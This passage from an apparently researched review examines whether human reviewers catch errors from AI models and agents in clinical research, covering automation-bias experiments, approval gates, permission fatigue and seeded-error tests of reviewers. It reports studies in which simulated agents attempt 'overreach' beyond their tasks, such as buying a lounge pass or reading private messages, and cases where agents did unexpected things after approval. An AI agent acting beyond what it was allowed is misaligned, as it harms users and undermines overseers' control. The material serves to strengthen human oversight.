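*HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for cancer records. Abstractors reviewed 13,609 data points from 50 patients whose extracted data differed most from earlier human work. The screen showed each value beside the passage it came from, with a button to mark it as complete. The abstractors accepted 94.1 percent of the data points unchanged, corrected 1.7 percent and added 4.2 percent that the system had missed.

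An abstractor may accept a value because it is right or because she hasn't noticed that it is wrong. If the abstractors caught every wrong value, 1.7 percent of the data points were wrong. If they caught only one in five, 8.5 percent were wrong, and 6.8 percent stayed in the data with a human's approval. The acceptance rate would be 94.1 percent in both cases.

The additions are some evidence that the abstractors were paying attention, since nobody can add a missing item just by clicking "complete". But the acceptance rate is harder to interpret because these 50 patients were the ones the system and the earlier abstractors had disagreed about most. Perhaps the earlier abstractors had made many mistakes, or perhaps the reviewers tended to accept what was on the screen, which would be automation bias. A second group of abstractors could have helped settle this by filling in the same fields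 without seeing the system's values.

*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of reviewers who decided from clinical notes whether each of 160 cancer patients had developed a skin reaction to immunotherapy. One pair worked unaided, and the other saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the excerpts that supported it.

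The unaided reviewers agreed with each other on 76.5 percent of patients and the assisted reviewers on 92.6 percent. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.50 for the unaided pair of reviewers and 0.82 for the assisted pair. A kappa of 0.50 means the unaided pair's agreement was halfway between the level expected by chance, about 53 percent here, and perfect agreement.

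Two people who see the same recommendation can agree just by following it. If both had accepted every recommendation, kappa would have been 1 regardless of how many were wrong. In this study, accuracy also improved. Judged against a specialist dermatologist, the assisted pair missed 9 percent of the reactions, compared with 21 percent for the unaided pair, and raised fewer false alarms. With only two people in each group, part of the difference may be due to the individuals. The time saved is also uncertain, because the reviewers estimated it themselves and the article reports it both as about half and as a fall from 15 to 10 minutes, which is a third.

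Agreement between models has the same weakness. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two LLM agents searched the records of patients with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, for symptoms and side effects. The agents agreed closely (kappa 0.93 across 60,530 judgements), but both could have misread the same phrase in the same way.

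### Three checks on extracted data

Flatiron Health, a company that supplies cancer data for research, has a framework called VALID with three parts: comparison with human abstractors, automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values, and replication of results from other data. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), who describe the framework in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, also recommend calculating accuracy separately for different groups of patients.

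Two abstractors independently code the same test patients, and the company compares the language model's performance with theirs. Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer*, did this for a dataset of 373,524 patients, using test sets of 349 to 500 patients. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real. For the initial diagnosis and its date, the model's score was 2.1 percent lower than the abstractors'.

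A test set of that size reveals little about a rare treatment. If ten of the test patients took a certain drug and the model recorded all ten correctly, its error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26 percent. The comparison may also overlook small errors in dates. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) applied VALID to British patients and counted a diagnosis date as correct if it was within 30 days. An error of that size could put a treatment before the diagnosis that led to it. *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) gives such a sequence as a reason not to rely on the accuracy of single variables.

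The automatic checks can find some of these problems. In the British data, Lhoste and colleagues checked that surgery to remove the prostate was rare among patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Of these patients, 0.3 percent had the surgery, compared with 15.2 percent of patients whose cancer had come back later. But a check like this won't find a plausible-looking error, such as the wrong one of two similar drugs, or start dates that are all two weeks late.

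Cohen argues that a dataset can pass both tests and still give a wrong answer to a research question, because small errors can add up across variables. VALID therefore also compares the results of whole analyses. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2023) had already used this approach on data extracted by machine learning. In one group of prostate cancer patients, Ward and colleagues found a median survival of 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the abstractors' data. Lhoste and colleagues also compared their extracted data with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for the most advanced stage was 85.4 percent in the extracted data and 84.3 percent in the registry.

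Replication can miss errors that cancel each other out, and a successful replication for one drug may not carry over to another. Replication helps least with a new question, because nobody knows the answer. VALID tests the extracted data, so a team using an agent would still have to check the cohort rules and the model formula. Flatiron's own staff carried out both prostate cancer evaluations.

### Sending only some fields to a human

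A team could save time by having people check only the fields where a model is likely to be wrong. Li, Deslandes and colleagues tested this idea in *Who Fails Where?* (2026) on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Each report had 185 fields. A human research assistant got 98.4 percent right, and the best of three small models running on a local computer got 86.0 percent.

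The model was right on 97.3 percent of dates and 92.7 percent of numbers, but only 77.3 percent of the fields with a fixed list of options, which often required it to interpret negations or medical terms. The human assistant rarely misunderstood a report and mostly made data-entry errors, such as failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. Li, Deslandes and colleagues suggest that software should check for mechanical errors while people review the fields that need interpretation. But 176 of the 185 fields in their data contained text or fixed options, so a person would still have to review 95 percent of the fields.

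Selection looks more useful in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which tested how accurately Claude models answered a registry's questions from the records of 25 heart patients. Before seeing any answers, abstractors had sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning each required. Average accuracy ranged from 96 percent for questions about medications and simple events to 62 percent for questions about when something happened.

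Of the 157 questions with enough answers to analyse, 26 were in the two hardest categories. Those 26 included 12 of the 18 questions on which the model's accuracy was below 80 percent. By sending only those 26 to people, a team could cover two thirds of the model's weakest questions while reviewing a sixth of the total. It would still miss six weak questions, including whether a patient had ever had a heart attack, which the model got right only 68 percent of the time.

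Relying on the model to flag uncertain answers would have worked poorly. Matheson and colleagues told it to decline questions when it wasn't confident, but it declined only 1 percent of questions overall and 4.9 percent of those about timing.

Dates were easy in the ultrasound reports, where a single report usually gives its date plainly, but hard in the registry, where a patient's arrival time may differ between the ambulance handover, the triage note and the bill. The team should therefore consider how many documents the model has to reconcile, as well as whether the field contains a date.

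Another option is to send people the records on which two models disagree. In the Rett syndrome study, the agents disagreed on 3.4 percent of judgements, or about 2,060, and the system recorded these symptoms as absent. A clinician could have reviewed them instead, but would not have caught errors the agents shared. It is also hard to predict which datasets will be difficult. Yan and Zhang's routing rule marked the dataset with the lowest match rate as suitable for full AI generation, without enhanced review. Teams should therefore also check a random sample of whatever their rule does not send for review.

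### What late discovery costs

A cohort error takes longer to correct when it is found at the end of the run, because other work depends on the cohort by then. In the earlier invented example, a cohort depended on six choices and had a 26 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong cohorts, whether she checks at the approval gate during the run or at the end. If correcting a cohort takes two hours at the gate and 20 hours at the end, the expected repair time per run is about 25 minutes at the gate and just over four hours at the end.

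The agent can do much of the rework overnight, but people must again approve the cohort, reread the code that changed and check charts for newly included patients. The charts they have already checked remain useful only if the definitions of the recorded values haven't changed.

Correcting an error after release is even harder. Lu, Zheng and Han cite corrections to cancer trial documents prepared for advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration. The final versions contained errors in arithmetic, censoring and the number of patients used to calculate percentages, even though drug companies routinely use manual review and independent programming.

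Knowing the hazard ratio can also bias the search for mistakes. A cardiologist who hoped the drug would work may look harder for errors when the ratio is 0.97 than when it is 0.80. To prevent this, the team can choose the charts to sample and write its list of code checks before anyone opens the results.

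## Do human reviewers catch the errors put before them?

Abstractors accepted 94 percent of HARMON-E's data points, but nobody knew how many were wrong, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully they checked. Researchers can plant errors to measure the detection rate, which is the share of errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches. This rate corresponds to r in the rule for asking.

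A reviewer might miss an error because they lack knowledge or time, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes only by comparing people who saw wrong advice with similar people who saw good advice or none. The clearest experiments of this kind tested clinicians making diagnoses, not experts reviewing data analyses.

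### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3 percent when it was correct.

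The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI product. Real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents. The residents read text reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The test had two versions, and a case with a sound estimate in one had a misleading estimate in the other. The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

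The table shows correct BI-RADS ratings for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists and correct choices of what to do next for the residents.

| Readers | Correct with sound advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
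| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' accuracy fell most in the cancer cases. When the AI put the risk too low, they chose the right next step 48 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the estimate was sound. They were somewhat less confident in the AI when its estimates were misleading, giving it a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for sound estimates. Among the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the median fell from 5 for sound estimates to 1 for misleading ones.

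Experience protected the advanced residents almost completely but Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists only in part, possibly because the residents read reports with the findings already in words and so had less to interpret. The planted errors were also large, and the residents had not first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which could have built up their trust. With only ten residents in each group, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

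Training in AI use was not enough to protect doctors from automation bias in a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

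The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gaps on the other three were about twice as large as these overall gaps. As Sánchez points out, every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

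Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a task closer to end-of-run validation, in which the AI had already done the work. The physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary for doctors, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four. In a survey, 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

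### How much of this is automation bias?

A doctor can reach the same wrong answer as an AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could measure how often this happened because it ran an AI assistant in every consultation but showed the doctors its suggestions in only some. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose.

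When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) where it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 29 matches to automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3 to 37), so seeing the suggestion may have had no effect.

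The doctors also did better overall with the assistant, listing the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations, compared with 65 percent without it. An exploratory analysis suggested that this benefit came from the harder cases, and that the assistant made doctors slightly worse on the easiest quarter of cases. At least one of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

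*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any AI advice.

People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A team that collects approvals one after another should therefore be careful about what each reviewer sees. A biostatistician who sees the cardiologist's approval on the cohort screen may treat it as evidence that the cohort is right.

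A missing warning can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39 percent, against 71 percent when they read the same images without AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. But the same could happen when an automatic check of an agent's code finds nothing and a biostatistician then reads the script less closely.

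### People who approve an agent's actions

At an approval gate, the reviewer decides whether to permit an action rather than making a diagnosis. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without a professional software background handle such decisions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant during a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

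Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions and 94.1 percent of the required ones, so they were not simply allowing everything. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

Some approvals of overreaching actions may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32 percent. Participants were most wary of a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which seven approved. In clinical analysis, the equivalent of the airport call might be an agent's offer to remove patients with incomplete records, which sounds helpful even though nobody asked for it.

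The other participants received fewer requests. For 44 of them, a language model screened the actions first and sent them ten to review, including all seven that overreached. These participants approved 46.1 percent of the overreaching actions. The remaining 35 set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that the assistant then asked about.

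This comparison of approval rates is exploratory and does not establish that setting rules makes people careless. Participants who chose "never" for private information, for example, were never asked about the private messages, so the people most opposed to such actions were not counted. Yan also extended recruitment by assigning new participants only to the group that set rules, so the assignment was not fully random. The designs also differed in several other ways.

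Yan had planned a different comparison in advance, the share of all overreach that each design blocked, including automatic blocks. That share was 20 percentage points lower for setting rules than for asking every time (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants reported high levels of control under all three designs, so a reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence that the review works.

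People who use agents at work may face hundreds of permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about these requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

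Practitioners give more attention to requests that look dangerous. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain more access to the system, and 63.6 percent when a request is unexpected. This works well when the danger is visible in the request, but a change from "40 or less" to "less than 40" in a script looks routine and can remove many patients from a study.

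Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. This figure is as hard to interpret as the abstractors' acceptance rate. If nearly all the requests were harmless, users might even have rejected too many.

Experienced users who approve fewer actions manually may also still be supervising the agent in other ways. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent as it works, and 52.3 percent said they check the result afterwards. Neither source shows whether people interrupt at the right moments. An interruption rate of 9 percent could mean that users catch most serious mistakes, or that they often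 stop work that was going well.

### Checking code that an agent wrote

A biostatistician who reviews an agent's script has a harder task than someone deciding whether to allow a purchase, because she has to work out what the code does. The closest evidence comes from software developers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They cite research on experienced developers who took two shortcuts when supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program).

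Both shortcuts would have failed in the eye study. The two best statistical plans came before the worst analyses, and the script that dropped 184 eyes would have passed any unit test that didn't include an eye exactly on the boundary.

In the same research, experts relied too much on agents when a task was slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. This could easily happen in clinical analysis. One agent in the eye study chose Python although the original analysis was in R. A biostatistician who works only in R could follow the general structure of such a script but miss that the software was treating each interval as a separate patient.

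Reviewers may also overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their paper also cites a finding that teams accepted code changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer comments, than changes written only by people. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler or better, so this is weak evidence of careless review. In another study the paper cites, students who used coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

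In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9 percent of respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 39.1 percent said they check them with another tool or agent. Of all respondents, 62.6 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something they hadn't expected. Reading the request carefully isn't enough to catch this kind of error, so someone has to check the result.

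Lu, Zheng and Han studied a more similar setting, although their seven reviewers, all biostatisticians, checked simulated trial tables rather than code. The reviewers tended to miss errors like those in the eye study's scripts, which could be found only by counting rows or comparing a formula with the plan.

### Evidence that reviewers use their own judgement

Experiments with planted errors may make reviewers look worse than they are at work, where they know their patients and face consequences. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China. Before their appointment, two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot, which then sent the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

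If the specialists had copied from these reports, their notes on the chatbot's patients should have differed from their notes on the other patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences when they compared history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers planted no errors. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, so some may have avoided being misled because they hardly read it. But 72 of the 111 called the chatbot useful for their decisions. The reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in about two thirds of cases. They disagreed outright in 3 to 6 percent of cases, depending on which part of the notes was compared,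 and in the rest the specialist had left that part blank.

Clinicians can also be selective about AI-drafted messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of the drafts they received. This is far from automatic approval, but it isn't evidence that they spotted errors, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response.

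The most encouraging figures come from *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, which reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Someone checking a transcript may remember the conversation or be able to replay it, and errors in the text often read as nonsense, which an analysis agent's errors rarely do. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. Patients excluded from a cohort are hard to notice for the same reason.

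### Does adding a human improve the result?

A reviewer who catches errors can still make the results worse by overruling correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone, especially on decision-making tasks. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) describes the second comparison. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

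In a trial that Sánchez describes, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not measure why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

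People often dismiss good advice from algorithms, a tendency called algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Expertise may therefore raise both r, the chance of correcting a wrong choice, and h, the chance of overturning a right one.

Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of its choices wrong, and a reviewer catches one third of those errors, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment, but also changes 2 percent of the correct choices to wrong ones. For every 100 choices, she corrects about 1.7 errors and introduces 1.9, so her review leaves the analysis slightly worse. If she caught 80 percent of the errors, she would correct four and introduce 1.9.

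In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching actions and 6 percent of the required ones. Overreaching actions made up 39 percent of the total. If they made up less than about 9 percent, reviewers with the same block rates would block more required actions than overreaching ones. Blocking a required action usually does less harm than allowing an overreaching one, because the agent can ask again, so review could still be worthwhile below that threshold.

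An agent and an expert can together outperform either one alone if each makes the choices they are better at. For example, an agent may be better at writing survival code, while a cardiologist is better at judging whether a broken hip should count as a readmission. So Vaccaro and colleagues' result doesn't mean that a team should leave everything to whichever is better on average. The risk is greatest when a person has the final say on choices that the agent handles better.

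### What separates scrutiny from a signature?

Researchers have rarely varied the conditions of review one at a time, so the evidence on what makes review work comes mostly from comparing studies with different tasks and reviewers. The evidence is strongest for expertise that fits the decision. The advanced residents had trained in breast imaging and resisted bad advice about it. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study were misled despite general training in AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. A senior cardiologist is a non-specialist when approving a model formula.

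Expertise may also fade with disuse. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who were looking for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. If the effect is real, a biostatistician who stops writing survival models may become worse at reviewing them.

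Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps doctors find growths and tumours but has not clearly helped them with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The AI's own explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence because it can increase trust without making errors easier to spot.

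People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues. So in the heart failure study, the cardiologist could write down roughly how many patients she expects before seeing the agent's count, and the data analyst could look up a few doses in the nurses' notes before opening the agent's table. The clinicians who found the faults in HACHI's models already knew, independently of the models, how doctors usually discover a brain bleed.

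Reviewers need time to catch errors, but time alone isn't enough. Yan's participants spent eight seconds on a decision, which is too short to compare a cohort rule with a patient's chart. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. But Qazi and colleagues' physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, and flawed advice still misled them.

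The evidence for limiting the number of requests is mostly self-reported. For example, a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful. In Yan's experiment, participants who received ten requests did not approve less overreach than those who received 18. Both numbers are probably too small to cause fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show that hundreds of requests would be harmless. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue.

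Finally, a reviewer has to be able to say no. Yan's participants could block an action with one click, but the cancer researchers who used Libretto mostly couldn't change its filters, even when they disagreed with them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people specify whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. Otherwise, a cardiologist who refuses one way of excluding patients with missing kidney measurements may soon receive a request to approve another. None of these studies tested how the effort of refusing affects scrutiny, but even a reviewer who has found a problem has a reason to sign if rejecting a cohort means 20 hours of rework just before a deadline and approving it takes one click.

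## How can a team test its own checkpoints?

A research team has to measure for itself whether its data analyst would notice a wrong drug table, because published detection rates come from radiologists, family doctors and other people doing other tasks. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) ask drug companies to do something similar in *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development. They treat human review as a part of the system that can fail and therefore needs its own test.

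The company first scores the agent's risk without giving any credit for human review:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. Each multiplier starts at 1 and rises if the output is hard to undo, hard to trace or likely to affect patients. One worked case, an AstraZeneca agent, closely resembles the one in the heart failure study. It builds cohorts and analyses patient databases, and humans approve the research question, the cohort, the analysis plan and the final report. The agent plans its own steps, so A is 8. Its work is easy to rerun and leaves a full record, so two multipliers stay at 1. The third is 1.25 because the work could indirectly affect patients. The score is 10, just enough for the "high" risk category.

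The four approval points don't lower that score. The company can take them into account only when it later assesses the risk that remains after its controls. The numbers are illustrative. With a smaller patient multiplier, the same agent scores 8.8 and drops to "moderate".

Under VITAL, review is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain harm. The company should test whether a failure is still visible on the screen when the reviewer is supposed to act, and whether the controls for approving, pausing and stopping keep working throughout a long run.

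Burugupalli and colleagues based the VITAL framework on 113 papers, standards and reports, a comparison of seven groups of regulations and standards, and interviews with 18 experts. Of the 113 sources, 90 discussed human interaction and governance, but only five treated limits on autonomy and approval gates as a validation problem. Most of the framework's developers work at AstraZeneca, the research company IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA, and AstraZeneca supported the work. The developers have not yet shown that companies using VITAL catch more failures. They plan a 12-to-18-month evaluation that may count how many prespecified failures the validation detects.

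### How to plant the errors

A team can run a seeded-error test by planting known errors among sound work and counting how many the reviewer catches. For example, it could test the approval screen where the data analyst sees the cohort rules, source tables and patient counts.

The team starts by collecting 100 such screens from finished studies whose cohorts two experts have checked separately. Without these checks, a supposedly sound screen may contain a real error, and the test would count an analyst's correct rejection of it as a false one.

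Next, a colleague puts one error into each of 20 screens. These should be errors that agents make, such as a strict inequality at the cutoff or the order table in place of the administration table. The colleague has to rerun each query with the error so that the patient counts change too. Otherwise the analyst might notice a mismatch that a real error would not produce.

Altering real work is better than inventing studies, because reviewers can often spot the invented ones. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians whether transcripts of medical visits were real or synthetic. The clinicians recognised the synthetic ones in 95 of 110 judgements, partly because the speakers never interrupted each other and the language was too polished. An analyst who can tell which screens are tests will read those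 more carefully.

A second colleague, who knows what the errors are, then tries to find each one using only what the screen shows. If she can't find one, the analyst can't either, and the team should fix the screen before testing anyone.

The team mixes the 100 screens into the analyst's ordinary work over several weeks. She should agree to the test beforehand but not know which screens are part of it. The test screens must all be copies with no connection to live studies, and someone has to keep a list of the planted errors, because a missed one could otherwise end up in a paper.

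For each screen, the team records whether the expert approved it, what she objected to, what correction she proposed and how many minutes she took. She is credited with a detection only if she identifies the planted error. If she rejects a screen with the wrong drug table because the age limit looks odd, she has missed the error.

### What 14 out of 20 means

Suppose the analyst produces these invented results and takes six minutes per screen on average, or ten hours in total.

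| Screens | Rejected for the right reason | Rejected for no good reason | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a planted error | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 80 sound | – | 4 | 76 |

The analyst caught 14 of 20 errors, a detection rate of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 percent. If her true rate were 46 percent, she would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of catching 14 or more, and if it were 88 percent, about the same chance of catching 14 or fewer. The test can't distinguish an analyst who misses half of all errors from one who misses one in seven. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 63 to 76 percent, but few teams could prepare that many errors.

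Her false rejection rate is 5 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 12 percent.

Both figures need adjusting before the team uses them in the rule for asking. In that rule, r is the chance that a wrong choice ends up right, so a caught error counts only if the analyst also proposes the right correction and the agent applies it. If that happened for 12 of the 14 errors she caught, r would be 60 percent. A false rejection adds to h only if the agent then changes a right choice to a wrong one. If the agent instead explains the rule it followed and the analyst approves the choice, the team loses only time.

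The test also makes the review look more productive than it is in ordinary work, because a fifth of its screens contain errors. The analyst catches one error about every 43 minutes in the test. If only five in 100 real screens are wrong, she catches 3.5 on average in the same ten hours, or about one every 2.9 hours.

Even a wide interval can be enough to make a decision. If each error would waste 20 hours, catching 3.5 of them saves 70 hours, or 46 at the bottom of the interval, and both are well above the ten hours of review. If each error would waste only two hours, she saves seven hours at the measured rate and 8.8 at the top of the interval, so the review takes longer than the rework it prevents.

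An average can also hide a weakness. For example, the analyst might have caught all ten wrong tables but only four of ten wrong cutoffs. Ten cutoffs are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely (the 95 percent interval is about 12 to 74 percent), but the six misses are a good reason to have software compare every cutoff with the plan. The result also applies only to that analyst and that kind of screen. The team needs a separate test for the cardiologist, who looks for different errors.

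VITAL calls for setting acceptance criteria before testing begins, which prevents a team from choosing a threshold to fit its results. The criterion has to suit the size of the test. An analyst who catches all 20 errors in a test has shown only that her true detection rate is probably above 83 percent, so a team that required proof of 90 percent would fail every analyst who took that test.

### Why approval rates and logs are not enough

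Suppose five of 100 screens are wrong. One reviewer rejects those five, while another rejects five correct screens and approves all five wrong ones. Both reviewers have a 95 percent approval rate in the audit log.

Logs are still necessary. Burugupalli and colleagues want each run to record who started it, the instructions, the sources, the agent's plans, every tool call and its output, the model version, the reviewer's actions and what happened next. With this record, the team can work out how a wrong table entered a study. It can also spot some bad reviews, such as when a reviewer opens a screen with six cohort rules and approves it three seconds later. But a reviewer who approves after ten minutes might have been reading carefully or talking on the phone, and the log can't show which errors the reviewer should have noticed.

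User feedback is similarly limited, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. Shah and colleagues studied Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded medical visits into chart entries. Between September and December, error reports fell from 79 to 30 percent of clinicians' feedback, while positive comments rose from 14 to 45 percent. The agent probably did improve, since engineers had fixed several of the reported problems, but the share of error reports could also have fallen because clinicians got tired of reporting them.

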